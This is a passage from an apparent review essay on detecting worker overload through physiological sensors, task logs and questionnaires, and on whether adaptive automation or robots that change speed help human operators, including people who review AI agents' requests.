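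Ye's account of rising expectations is a stronger reply, because it grants that people improve. Suppose that after six months the reviewer can do a review in 1.2 minutes instead of 1.5. With three agents sending 30 requests an hour, she is now busy 60 per cent of the time, and the average request takes three minutes to get through instead of six. Her manager notices the slack and gives her a fourth agent. At 40 requests an hour she is busy 80 per cent of the time, and the average request takes six minutes again. She has less slack than when she started, and a fifth agent would fill all her time and leave a growing backlog. Amazon's rules have the same effect, because they raise the monthly minimum when workers speed up.

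A stronger version of the objection is that the agents will improve too. An agent that makes fewer mistakes and asks fewer needless questions would relieve the reviewer without her having to adapt, and a survey taken in early 2026 can't show how she would feel working with the agents of 2028. Whether she benefits depends on what her employer does with the time saved. Some apparent adaptation will be approval fatigue, where a reviewer gets faster because she has stopped reading what she approves.

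## Can overload be detected reliably?

A reviewer's approval log can't show whether she has become more skilled or has stopped reading, so the case for sensing depends on finding signals that can. Researchers have looked for them in the heart, skin, eyes and brain, in typing, and in records of the work itself, and have also asked people directly.

### What each signal responds to

| Signal | What it responds to | How fast | What else moves it | How intrusive it is |
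|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | Effort and arousal, which make the beat more even | A minute or more | Movement, posture, breathing, caffeine, fever | Chest strap or watch |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, through sweat | Seconds | Heat, movement, loose electrodes | Electrodes on the hand or wrist |
| Pupil size | Mental effort and interest | About a second | Light above all, and some drugs | Special glasses, or a camera on the eyes |
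| Blinks | Visual demand and tiredness | Up to a minute | Dry air, contact lenses | Camera on the face |
| EEG | Alertness and effort | Seconds, after averaging | Muscle movement, electrical equipment, sleepiness | Electrodes on the scalp |
| Typing and mouse movement | Speed, hesitation, corrections | Seconds to minutes | The task, the keyboard, a sore hand | Nothing to wear, but constant recording |
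| Task logs | Amount and timing of work, errors | At once | Faulty records, workers' tricks | Nothing to wear |
| Asking | How loaded the person feels | A few seconds an answer | Mood, memory, fear of the consequences | An interruption |

Heart and skin signals track the difficulty of a task when conditions are stable. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* cites a driving simulator experiment with 121 people in which heart rate variability, skin conductance and breathing rate all changed as the driving got harder. But conditions in factories and warehouses are rarely stable. In *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, Chen, Wang and Deng (2026) had 12 people guide a robot arm along a corrugated surface at temperatures of 18, 24 and 30 degrees. Skin conductance was much higher at 24 degrees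 than at 18, but no higher at 30 than at 24. Accuracy and speed were the same at all three temperatures.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people kept up their performance in the warmer rooms by making more bodily effort. But muscle and pupil measures of effort did not change with temperature, so a simpler explanation is that people were sweating to cool down. Each temperature was also tested on a different day, so some of the difference may come from the day. If sweating to cool down explains the result, a headset that slowed down whenever a picker's skin conductance rose would be responding to the heat.

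Pupils widen with mental effort, but they respond far more to light. Chen and colleagues used a measure of the pupil's small, rapid fluctuations, and it barely changed between dim and bright rooms. A harder problem is that pupils may not widen steadily as work gets more difficult. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty. A narrower pupil could therefore mean boredom or overload, which call for opposite changes in the pace of work.

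EEG is similarly ambiguous. NASA's engagement index treats theta waves as a sign of relaxation, while many workload researchers treat theta at the front of the head as a sign of effort. In *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, people who rated their workload higher on NASA-TLX had less frontal theta, which fits NASA's index but not the other view. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* finds that no signal is clearly best. One earlier review recommended heart rate variability, another covered 19 studies that had not recorded it, and most studies that compared EEG with heart and eye measures favored EEG.

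Measuring typing and mouse movement would suit the reviewer best, since she already uses a keyboard and mouse, but the evidence on these signals is thin. *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn et al., 2025) cites a 2017 study that found them workable and unobtrusive. A reviewer who approves requests with a single click also produces few keystrokes to analyze.

Asking people about their workload works better than its reputation suggests. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021) cite a comparison, in simulated and real driving, that rated how strongly different measures changed with load on a scale from 0 to 1. The NASA-TLX questionnaire scored 0.95, a reaction-time test 0.76 and a brain response 0.33. Researchers who study people working with robots also seem to trust questionnaires, since 14 of the 19 workload studies in *Human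 Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* used them.

People usually fill in NASA-TLX after a task, when it is too late to adjust the pace. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* describes Instantaneous Self Assessment, in which people give a quick rating while they work. Drivers in one experiment did so every eight seconds, though Boehm and colleagues expect such frequent questions to interfere with the work. One question an hour would interrupt a picker very little, but she may understate her load if she thinks a high rating will count against her.

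### Accuracy in the laboratory

The highest accuracy figures come from studies that test a program on the kind of data it learned from. *Human-centered industry 5.0 technologies for occupational risk reduction* (Risco-Ojeda, Moreno-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 studies of technologies meant to make work safer. It reports accuracies of 77.8 per cent for predicting mental workload from a combination of brain measures, 88.4 per cent for detecting stress with a wearable heart monitor, and 99.7 per cent for detecting stress with wearable sensors. It cautions against treating such figures as typical of the technologies, because the studies differ so much in design. It also rates 18 of the 78 studies as having a high risk of bias, in every case because the setting was too unlike a real workplace.

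The 77.8 per cent comes from *Multimodal Assessment of Cognitive Workload Using Neural, Subjective and Behavioural Measures* (Zakeri, Arif and colleagues, 2023). Participants sorted boxes that a collaborative robot handed over, and the robot did not wait if they were still busy with the previous one. In the harder episodes, they also had to press a pedal whenever they heard a beep. The researchers recorded EEG and used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Even in a laboratory, the data from four of the 13 participants was too poor to use.

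The program predicted how many beeps people missed. It was right in 28 of 36 cases (nine people with four harder episodes each), or 77.8 per cent, so three more errors would have brought the figure below 70 per cent. The number of missed beeps also did not differ significantly between the episodes, which makes it a doubtful sign of overload. When Zakeri and colleagues tried to predict NASA-TLX scores instead, the best result was 69.4 per cent. It fell to 58.3 per cent under a stricter test that held back the same person's data from every episode.

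In a larger study, Oppelt and colleagues recorded 83 people during a memory test, a driving simulation and two video games. They measured how often a program ranked a random stretch of a hard task above a random stretch of an easy one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The program scored 83 per cent using eye tracking, 74 per cent using facial expressions, and only 62 per cent using heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals together. Combining the different kinds of signal raised the score to at most 87 per cent.

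In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) used only a webcam to detect workload. Seventy-two people did four tasks at once, modeled on a pilot's, at three levels of difficulty. A program identified the level 85 per cent of the time from the movements of a person's head, eyes and mouth, compared with 55 per cent for a program that used their performance. However, some of those movements came directly from the tasks. People's mouths moved more at the harder levels, probably because they had more radio messages to answer, and they looked down more often, probably to use the keyboard. Such a program may partly be measuring the number of messages, which the software that sends them could record without a camera.

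### New people, new days, new tasks

The webcam program's accuracy dropped to 43 per cent on people it had not seen in training, where guessing would give 33 per cent. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) gives the usual explanation for such drops in EEG research. People's brains and bodies differ so much that the same workload produces very different recordings, and a program can end up relying on traits that identify the person. For example, if one picker's heart beats 60 times a minute at an easy pace and 75 when she is overloaded, an alarm set at 68 works well for her. The same alarm would go off all day for a colleague whose heart beats 74 times a minute at an easy pace.

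Wearable sensors do somewhat better on new people. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) trained a program on 20 people and tested it on a twenty-first, repeating this until each person had been the test case. The program's average balanced accuracy was 71 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of loaded moments the program caught and the share of other moments it correctly left alone. Results varied between people with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so the program probably did little better than guessing for a few of them.

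Training the program on the person who will use it improves its accuracy. With two minutes of data at each difficulty level, a personal version of Sale and colleagues' program was 50 per cent accurate. With more data, it reached 73 per cent and was still improving. But to collect this data, a warehouse would have to overload each new picker on purpose, and her readings would change as she got better at the job.

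Recordings of the same person also vary from one day to the next. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested several programs that detect from EEG whether a passenger has noticed danger. All of them did worse on a recording from another day, even though the people and the procedure were the same. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent and the others between 54 and 73. Detecting overload is a different problem, but the causes of the decline, such as a change of mood or a slightly different fit of the electrodes, would affect it too.

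Detection can be even less reliable on a new task. When Oppelt and colleagues left one of their four tasks out of the training data and then tested the program on that task, it failed completely in some cases. This matters to any employer who buys a sensor tested on drivers and gives it to people who pack boxes. Boehm and colleagues recall that researchers in the 1990s already expected routine measurement of brain function at work in the near future. As of October 2026, Risco-Ojeda and colleagues still listed reliance on laboratory testing and a lack of long-term studies among the field's main weaknesses.

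### When the measures disagree

A detector's accuracy can be calculated only if the right answer is known. Oppelt and colleagues note that their program estimates how difficult the experimenters made the task, because nobody can directly measure how loaded a person is. In daily life, no experimenter sets the difficulty, and the available measures of load often disagree.

In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025), students wore a Garmin smartwatch and answered four short surveys a day for 85 days. The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100, based on heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, each extra point on a seven-point scale of "I feel stressed right now" was associated with a rise of only about half a point in the watch's score. A student who went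 from no stress to the maximum would therefore gain about three points, while a typical student's score varied by about 22 points. For many students, the watch's score tended to fall as reported stress rose. The watch's measure of energy tracked reported tiredness somewhat better, and its record of sleep matched the students' own accounts fairly well.

Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, pointed out that heart rate also rises with joy and sexual arousal, according to Gizmodo's *New study finds smartwatches aren't that good at measuring stress*. The watch could still be measuring something real about the body that the students did not notice or would not call stress. But a system that slowed the work based on the watch's stress score would rarely do so when workers felt they needed it.

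Bodily signs of stress can also rise when work is going well. Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*, had 79 students work with a robot to steer a ball along a path. When a marker on the screen showed where the ball should go next, they finished in 1.23 minutes on average, compared with 2.05 minutes without help. With the marker, 77 per cent rated comfort positively, compared with 33 per cent without help. Yet the average stress index, which is calculated from the heartbeat, was also highest with the marker. A system that treated a high index as overload might have removed the help that people liked best.

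The difference in the stress index was small, and statistically significant against only one of the other four conditions. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Biton and colleagues suggest that the higher index reflects engagement. They recommend measuring heart rate variability, with privacy safeguards, to test a new workstation rather than to monitor people continuously.

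Performance is no clearer a sign of overload. As the load rose in Sale and colleagues' experiment, people got worse at tracking a target and managing fuel, but better at answering radio messages. Whether they were overloaded at the highest level depends on which task mattered most, and sensors cannot determine that.

Most of these programs therefore detect that one task is harder than another, or that a person is more aroused than before, but not overload, which has to involve some harm. A designer would do better to start from the specific harm the system should prevent. For the reviewer, that might be approving a request she would have rejected if she had read it properly, and the designer could check which signals predict that mistake. For a picker, it might be a back injury, but such injuries can take months to develop, so the designer can't check an afternoon's signals against them that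 day.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose a detector checks a worker 1,000 times and she is overloaded on 100 of those occasions. With 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity, it catches 80 of the 100 cases of overload and gives false alarms on 180 of the other 900 occasions. It therefore gives 260 alarms, of which 80, or about 31 per cent, are correct.

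This problem is easy to miss in laboratory studies because the experimenters decide how often the work is hard. In an experiment with equal numbers of hard and easy trials, where the worker is overloaded half the time, 80 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Overall accuracy is misleading too. In the first example, a device that never gave an alarm would be right 90 per cent of the time, while the working detector would be right only 80 per cent of the time. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity were both 71 per cent, roughly what wearables achieved on new people, only about 21 per cent of its alarms in that example would be right.

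One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, the detector would catch 64 of the 100 overloaded moments and give 36 false alarms, so 64 per cent of alarms would be right. But errors caused by a hot room or a strong coffee last for an hour or more, so a second reading repeats them. Waiting for a second alarm also delays help for people who are overloaded.

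Whether 31 per cent is good enough depends on what an alarm does. If it makes three software agents each send a request every seven minutes instead of every six, the false alarms slow them for 18 per cent of the shift, and they send about six fewer requests in eight hours. That is a small loss for catching most of the overload. If each alarm alerts a supervisor or stops a production line, 180 false alarms in 1,000 checks would make the system unusable, and people would soon ignore it.

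### Whose readings go wrong

Detection errors will probably affect some people more than others. Beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, slow the heart and could mask signs of strain. Pregnancy raises the resting heart rate and could set off false alarms. A tremor changes how a person types and moves a mouse, and facial paralysis changes what a webcam records. Most smartwatches measure the pulse by shining light into the skin, and because melanin absorbs some of that light, the signal may be weaker in people with darker skin.

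The size of these errors is mostly unknown, because the studies left out many of the people they would affect. Zakeri and colleagues accepted only healthy adults between 18 and 55 and excluded anyone with a motor disability, a neurological disorder or a past head injury. Chen and colleagues excluded people with a history of heart, muscle, nerve or severe breathing problems that might affect the task. Biton and colleagues' students were all between 22 and 28. The two Amazon workers aged 59 and 63 in the Polish inspections would have been too old for Zakeri's experiment, though an overload detector should protect people like them.

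An average can hide a detector's failures on some workers. If a detector is right 90 per cent of the time for 90 workers and 50 per cent of the time for the other ten, its maker can truthfully advertise 86 per cent accuracy. Comparing each person with her own baseline solves part of the problem, but a baseline shifts during a pregnancy or after a change of medication. The worker would then have to recalibrate the system, and might have to tell her employer why.

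### Predicting load from the work itself

Some of these problems disappear if software predicts load from recent events in the task instead of from bodily measurements. Boehm and colleagues tested this with 46 people who looked after a simulated fleet of three, five or seven drones in two one-hour sessions on different days. Each drone lost 5 per cent of its fuel per second, and participants could refuel it only once it was below 25 per cent, which left them five seconds before it crashed. They had to hold the mouse over a drone to see its fuel level.

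A small motor on each participant's shoulder buzzed every three to five seconds, and the participant had to press a pedal in response. Slow or missed responses indicated that the drones were taking up most of the person's attention. Participants responded more slowly and missed more buzzes as the number of drones increased. The researchers then built statistical models to predict the responses from what had just happened in the game, and tested the models on people whose data they had not used to build them.

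Recording only whether an event had happened, such as a crash or an attempt to refuel, predicted little. Three more specific measures worked better: how low the tanks were, with the emptiest counting most; how many well-timed fuel checks the person had made in the last three seconds; and how many times they had tried to refuel too early. A typical change in any of these slowed the response by about as much as adding two drones. Together, they also predicted crashes in the next five seconds much better than the simple events did.

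None of them helped to predict which buzzes people would miss; only the number of drones and the time spent on the task did. Boehm and colleagues suspect that people sometimes forgot about the buzzer, in which case a missed buzz is a poor sign of overload. They also excluded participants who missed more than 45 per cent of the buzzes in at least two of the three difficulty levels. This removed seven people on the first day and five on the second. Some of them may have been the most overloaded, so the models' results may not apply to them.

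The method is practical because people need the buzzer only while developers are building the model. A company could ask a few volunteers to wear one for several days while they review agents' requests, find out which logged events coincide with slow responses to the buzzer, and then rely on the log alone. Likely signs of overload include the number of open requests, how many of them involve deleting something, and how often a reviewer reopens a request she has just approved, which resembles checking the fuel again. The company would have to repeat this for each kind of work, and probably again as people gained experience, because the participants were already responding about 4 or 5 per cent faster on the second day.

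Such a model would still have trouble with a reviewer who has stopped reading. She reopens nothing, so by that measure she would seem to be coping well. But the number of requests and her hours worked would be the same as before, and in the drone experiment the equivalents of those two were the only measures that helped predict both slow and missed responses.

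## Does adaptive automation help its operator?

An adaptive system could make work easier even if its detector is often wrong. It could also make work harder despite a perfect detector, if each change came too late or distracted the person more than it relieved her. To find out whether adaptation helps, researchers have to compare people who work with an adaptive system with people who work without one. The result depends heavily on what the second group gets instead.

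Suppose software slows the reviewer's three agents whenever it judges her to be overloaded, for a total of 90 minutes in a shift. If she does better than a colleague whose agents never slow down, that may simply be because she had less work. Researchers therefore use a yoked control, in which another colleague gets the same 90 minutes of slower work at the same times of day, however that colleague is coping. If the reviewer still does better, the software's timing probably helped her. A manager might also want a comparison with a colleague whose agents run at the slower rate all day, because that arrangement needs no sensor.

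### Help at the right moment

Prinzel and colleagues used yoked control because frequent switching can improve tracking, and that alone might make an adaptive system look good. They split 36 students into three groups of 12, all of whom did the joystick tracking task while counting the high notes in a stream of tones. In the adaptive group, each person's EEG engagement index determined when the computer took over the tracking. Each person in the yoked group got the exact sequence of switches that someone in the adaptive group had produced. The third group got a similar number of switches at random times.

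Each participant did two 16-minute sessions, one based on negative feedback, which is meant to steady engagement, and one based on positive feedback, which is meant to push it to extremes. Across both sessions, the adaptive group's average tracking error was 8.6, compared with 11.1 for the yoked group and 10.5 for the random group. Its average NASA-TLX workload was 64, compared with about 88 for each of the other groups.

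The benefit came only with negative feedback, although the sensor was the same with positive feedback. The published averages imply that the adaptive group rated its workload in the low 40s with negative feedback and in the mid-80s with positive feedback, nearly as high as the other groups' ratings. With negative feedback, the adaptive group also counted the tones more accurately and had stronger brain responses to the high notes, usually a sign of spare attention.

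The yoked group did not have a steady pace, though. With negative feedback, the computer took over the tracking or gave it back about every 14 seconds, at moments that suited someone else. Badly timed switching may be worse than none, and if so, the comparison makes the adaptive system look better than it is. An earlier experiment by the same team avoided this problem by comparing the system with tracking by hand throughout. According to Bailey and colleagues, tracking was about 15 per cent better with the adaptive system. But that comparison can't show whether the improvement came from good timing or simply from having help.

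Well-timed help also improved operators' performance in an experiment with a simulated drone mission. A neural network used their body signals to detect periods of high mental workload, and they performed better with help during those periods than with help at random times or no help. The gain was larger when the researchers set the criterion for help separately for each operator instead of using a group average, as one would expect given how much people's bodies differ.

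### The same index without the gain

Bailey and colleagues gave students more to do. As well as tracking the circle, the students watched four gauges for faults that the automation had failed to correct, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and tried to remember the readings on the surrounding dials. Only the tracking ever switched to the computer. After 20 minutes of practice, each student did three 15-minute sessions.

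In one experiment, an EEG loop based on negative feedback switched the tracking for half the students, and the others were their yoked partners. In another, half the students could press the space bar to hand over the tracking for ten seconds, and their yoked partners got the same relief without asking. Each experiment began with 40 people and ended with 36 (18 per group) after the researchers excluded four who could not do the tasks adequately. Lower numbers are better for both kinds of error and for workload.

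| | EEG loop | Its yoked partners | Space bar | Its yoked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Faults caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Dials recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

None of the differences between the EEG group and its yoked partners was statistically significant. The EEG group caught more faults and recalled more dials but did slightly worse at tracking and fuel management. Bailey and colleagues suggest the two groups may have set slightly different priorities.

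They did find one effect, among students whose answers to a questionnaire before the experiment showed that they readily trust automated devices. These students recalled fewer dials when their switches came from somebody else's brain (the yoked group), but not when the switches came from their own. The researchers conclude that the adaptive system may protect complacent people from losing track. However, the specific differences they report are between trusting students in the yoked group and less trusting students in both groups. For the most important comparison, between trusting students with and without the adaptive system, they do not report a significant difference.

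The two teams shared several members and used the same brain index, the same tracking task and yoked partners, yet their results differ surprisingly widely. Most of the gap comes from the yoked participants, who did not have the adaptive system. Prinzel's rated their workload at 88 for steering a circle and counting tones. Bailey's rated theirs at 63, although they also had to look after gauges, pumps and dials. If the combination of tasks had determined the ratings, Bailey's participants would be expected to report the higher workload. Something about Prinzel's experiment seems to have made badly timed switches unusually unpleasant, but neither paper identifies it.

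Several other differences may have contributed. The computer took over one of two tasks in Prinzel's experiment but only one of several in Bailey's, so it removed a smaller share of the work. Prinzel's group recorded each person's normal engagement while the person sat quietly, and Bailey's recorded it during practice, so the two systems switched at different points. Workload ratings also varied widely among Bailey's students, and with 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of five points.

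Bailey and colleagues also point out that some earlier successes of the EEG system came from comparing negative with positive feedback. Such a comparison shows that people do better with a loop designed to steady them than with one designed to unsettle them, but not that they do better than in ordinary work.

### Student air traffic controllers

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) reports the brain-triggered experiment closest to a real workplace. Twelve students at the end of a three-year course at France's national civil aviation school in Toulouse controlled simulated air traffic for two 15-minute periods, each of which started quietly and became busy. During one period, software changed the radar screen whenever the controller's EEG reading passed a personal threshold. It then showed only critical alarms, highlighted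 the aircraft calling on the radio, made collision warnings more conspicuous and hid aircraft that would not cross the controller's sector. During the other, the software took the same readings but left the screen alone.

The software had learned each person's threshold from a three-minute easy scenario and a three-minute hard one. It could tell the easy scenario from the hard one about 75 per cent of the time. To avoid constant switching, it averaged its readings over 30 seconds.

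The adaptive automation changed the screen more often in the busy part, as intended. Controllers were quicker at routine operations, such as handing an aircraft over to the next sector, when it was on. The EEG measure of workload rose significantly from the quiet part to the busy part only when the automation was off. Controllers also rated their own workload lower on the NASA-TLX with the automation on. That difference was not statistically significant, although the paper's discussion treats it as confirmation.

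This is encouraging but weak evidence. Aricò and colleagues ran seven statistical tests, and four gave statistically significant results, but only narrowly, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.045 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The EEG reading also both triggered the help and served as a measure of its success. A screen with fewer aircraft on it might change a person's brain signals without making the job easier.

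A more basic problem is that the study had no yoked group and no group that had the help all the time. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling might help any controller at any time, in which case controllers wouldn't need to wear electrodes. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test this.

The system also didn't change the pace, since aircraft arrived at the same rate whether the help was on or off. The software only made them easier to deal with. Similar help might suit the reviewer. When she is overloaded, the software could hide routine notifications and move requests that involve deleting data to the top, without slowing the agents.

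### The cost of deciding

Bailey's space-bar experiment is the clearest evidence against letting operators decide when to get help. The students who could call for help found the work harder than their yoked partners did, and their fuel-management error was 43 per cent higher, even though the partners had no control over the help and got it when the students called for it.

The physical effort of pressing the key can't explain much of this. Most students left the tracking to the computer only about 7 per cent of the time, or about 19 presses in 45 minutes, although a few used it for up to 40 per cent. Bailey and colleagues blame the extra work of monitoring one's own performance and judging when it has slipped far enough to need help. The instructions may have added pressure too, since they told students to automate as much as they felt necessary to do their best, which made them responsible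 for a poor result.

Workload was the only significant difference between the EEG group (58.6) and the space-bar group (73.5). The researchers expect that performance would also differ in longer sessions, but they have not tested this. This comparison is less reliable than the ones with yoked partners because the two groups come from separate experiments. The researchers also acknowledge that ten seconds of relief at a time may be a poor way to give people control.

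Still, the EEG group and both yoked groups rated their workload between 58 and 64, and only the students who had to decide for themselves rated it above 70. This supports sparing people the decision more than it supports monitoring their brain activity, because students who were given another participant's schedule reported about the same workload as the EEG group. On this evidence, a timer or a simple rule might have worked as well.

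Adaptive automation may help operators only after they have practiced with it. In *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, people controlled several simulated drones on three days within a week. Body signals activated the automation in one condition, operators activated the same automation themselves in another, and in a third it never came on. For the first two days, operators engaged about the same proportion of their targets in all three conditions. On the third day, they did best when body signals activated the automation. A delayed benefit is plausible because the system and its users were adjusting to each other. A difference on one day out of three is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, hour-long experiments will miss it.

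When software offers help that operators can accept or decline, as Vogl's did with US Army aviators, they still decide whether to use it but don't have to notice when they need it. That may be why activating the automation themselves helped Vogl's pilots but not Bailey's students.

### How often the software should prompt

Cummings and colleagues came closest to testing pace itself. In their simulation, unmanned vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones, with the operator's approval. Planning software could produce a new plan within seconds, but it prompted the operator, with a lit button and an audible alert, only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could accept, reject or change the plan, or ignore the prompt, since the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan.

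More frequent prompts kept operators busy more of the time and made the whole network perform worse. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, also reports that about 35 per cent of the participants were frustrated with the planner, and some wrote that it did not share their priorities. Operators who cooperated with the planner did better and were less busy, but they may have been better operators to begin with, since people who played video games were more likely to cooperate.

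In a follow-up, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 operators had a dial that set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turned the prompts off. Each operator did three 15-minute missions, one starting with a 30-second interval, one with 45 seconds and one with 120 seconds, in varying order.

| Starting interval | Operators who never touched the dial | Mean interval over the mission | Median interval |
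|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The means and medians differ because a few operators lengthened the short intervals a lot, while many left them unchanged. Operators were somewhat more willing to speed up a slow planner than to slow down a fast one, possibly because they were bored. This is a bad sign for adjustable planners that start fast. Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when the planner started at 30 seconds, yet many of them never changed that setting.

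The time operators actually left between looking at new plans also varied about twice as much from person to person when the planner started slowly, at 120 seconds, as when it started at 30. If the same is true of a picker's headset, starting the dial at sixty items an hour should reveal which pickers want to go faster, whereas those who want to slow down might go unnoticed if it starts at ninety.

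The dial's one clear benefit was that operators were about equally busy whichever interval they started with, whereas with fixed intervals, faster prompts had made them busier. Clare and colleagues conclude that people can regulate their own workload when they control how often the software interrupts them. This supports letting workers set the pace, but it conflicts with Bailey's result. The results probably differ because operators adjusted the dial only two or three times in fifteen minutes, while Bailey's students had to decide again for every ten seconds of relief.

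But the dial did not improve overall performance. Every operator had one, so the claim about workload depends on a comparison with the earlier experiment. More than half the operators had used the simulator in a previous experiment at least a month before. These operators were slightly busier than the others and searched slightly more ground.

The starting interval affected the results but not how often, on average, operators opened the screen that compares plans. The extra prompts at 30 seconds may therefore have done harm just by interrupting operators, since each came with a light and a sound. A reviewer's software could avoid these interruptions by silently adding requests to a list.

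In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, which seems to be an earlier report on the same experiment, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that replanning more often led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. The best rate depended on whether destroying or tracking targets mattered more, and neither a sensor nor a dial can determine that.

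Letting operators control what the planner aims for may matter as much as letting them control how often it asks. The main experiment in Clare's thesis, with 30 participants, compared a planner with fixed goals to versions whose goals the operator could change during a mission. Operators who could combine several goals rated their own performance and confidence highest and had more attention to spare, but their overall performance was no better than with fixed goals. Operators who could pick only one goal at a time did better at that goal, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke the rules of the mission, for example by destroying a target without permission. Similarly, a reviewer who could only tell her agents to work faster might get faster work that sometimes breaks the rules.

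### From the simulator to a shift

When a computer takes over the tracking, it does all the work, so the operator has no backlog when she gets the task back. Pickers and reviewers rarely get that kind of help. If a headset slows down, somebody still has to pick the items later, and a request that an agent holds back for an hour still needs a review. The tracking experiments therefore probably overstate how much an adaptive pace would help with work that can only be postponed. Experiments with planning prompts are a better guide for the reviewer, provided her agents can also carry on with an approved plan while she ignores them.

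The speed of the switching doesn't transfer either. At ninety items an hour, a picker spends 40 seconds on each item. A headset that switched modes every 14 seconds, as Prinzel's system did with the tracking, would switch almost three times per item. A real system would have to adjust over minutes or hours, which the experiments with EEG loops hardly tested.

The experiments probably understate the benefits in other ways. The simulated tasks were hard, but Bailey's students worked for only 45 minutes after practice, even with three sessions in a row, and fatigue from a night shift takes many hours to build up. A system that detected a controller tiring at four in the morning might help far more than one that detected a busy five minutes, or it might fail because slower work makes the controller sleepier.

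The participants also had little at stake, since their wages didn't depend on the fuel tanks and no supervisor read the log of key presses. A warehouse picker may be afraid to ask for relief, which would make the space bar look worse than it did in the laboratory. She may also distrust a machine that slows her down without her request, which would make the EEG loop look worse.

Lighter work may not lead to more careful work. In Bailey's experiment with the space bar, students caught 80 per cent of the automation's failures when it failed 10 per cent of the time, but 91 per cent when it failed 35 per cent of the time. People seem to watch less closely when a system is usually right. As her agents improve, the reviewer could likewise become less likely to catch their remaining mistakes. Slowing the requests down would give her time to read them, but no added reason to read them closely.

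These experiments were also too short to detect the harm that Karasek linked to a lack of control, which develops over months or years in a job. Having to decide when to ask for help raised the students' workload during an hour in a laboratory. That is a real drawback, but it isn't evidence of how a picker would feel after two years with a headset that never let her decide.

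## Does a robot that changes its speed help its partner?

In the simulator experiments, help meant taking a task away or sending fewer prompts. A robot arm can also help by moving more slowly. This may make it less alarming to stand beside, but it also slows the work if the person has to wait for the arm. Most of the robot experiments compare an adaptive robot with one that runs at full speed. The adaptive robot is therefore also slower, so a good result may only show that people prefer slower robots.

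### How the arm moves and how fast work arrives

*Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies and lists the robot's speed and closeness among the influences on people's stress and workload. Results vary between studies. Hostettler and colleagues cite an experiment in which workload rose with the robot arm's speed only above a threshold. Distance made no difference, possibly because participants could step back when they liked.

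A larger experiment found that the way a robot arm avoided people had no effect on their workload. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026), 111 people interacted with an arm that either sped up or slowed down as it moved out of their way, and kept either a short or a long distance. Average scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire ranged only from 2.38 to 2.56 across the four combinations, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 within each. People did rate the arm as more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough when it slowed down to avoid them than when it sped up.

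Lopez and colleagues conclude that designers can vary the style of a robot's movement without making it harder to work with. But workload was low throughout their experiment, so it had little room to fall. They also varied how the arm moved and not how often work arrived, which may matter more. *PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which how much people felt they could depend on a robot varied with the length of the work cycle but not with the arm's pattern of speed. Operators in that experiment also preferred to decide the timing themselves.

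A robot can also be too slow for its partner. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), people carried an object with a robot, and more than 60 per cent said it moved more slowly than they wanted. They also felt less free to move as they wished than people in earlier studies who had carried things with a human partner.

### A robot that slows down near people

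Hostettler and colleagues, at the University of St. Gallen, used their Lego workplace to test an arm that slows down when people come close. A depth camera measured how far the participant's torso was from the center of the robot. The arm ran at full speed when the person was more than a meter away, slowed in steps to 30 per cent of that speed as the person came nearer, and steered around anyone within 40 centimeters. In the comparison version, the arm always ran at full speed along the same path.

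The 16 participants also wore an eye tracker, but the researchers recorded pupil size only to evaluate the two versions, not to control the robot. They had also considered heart rate variability as a trigger, but rejected it after finding that the signal took one to two minutes to settle after deliberate fast breathing.

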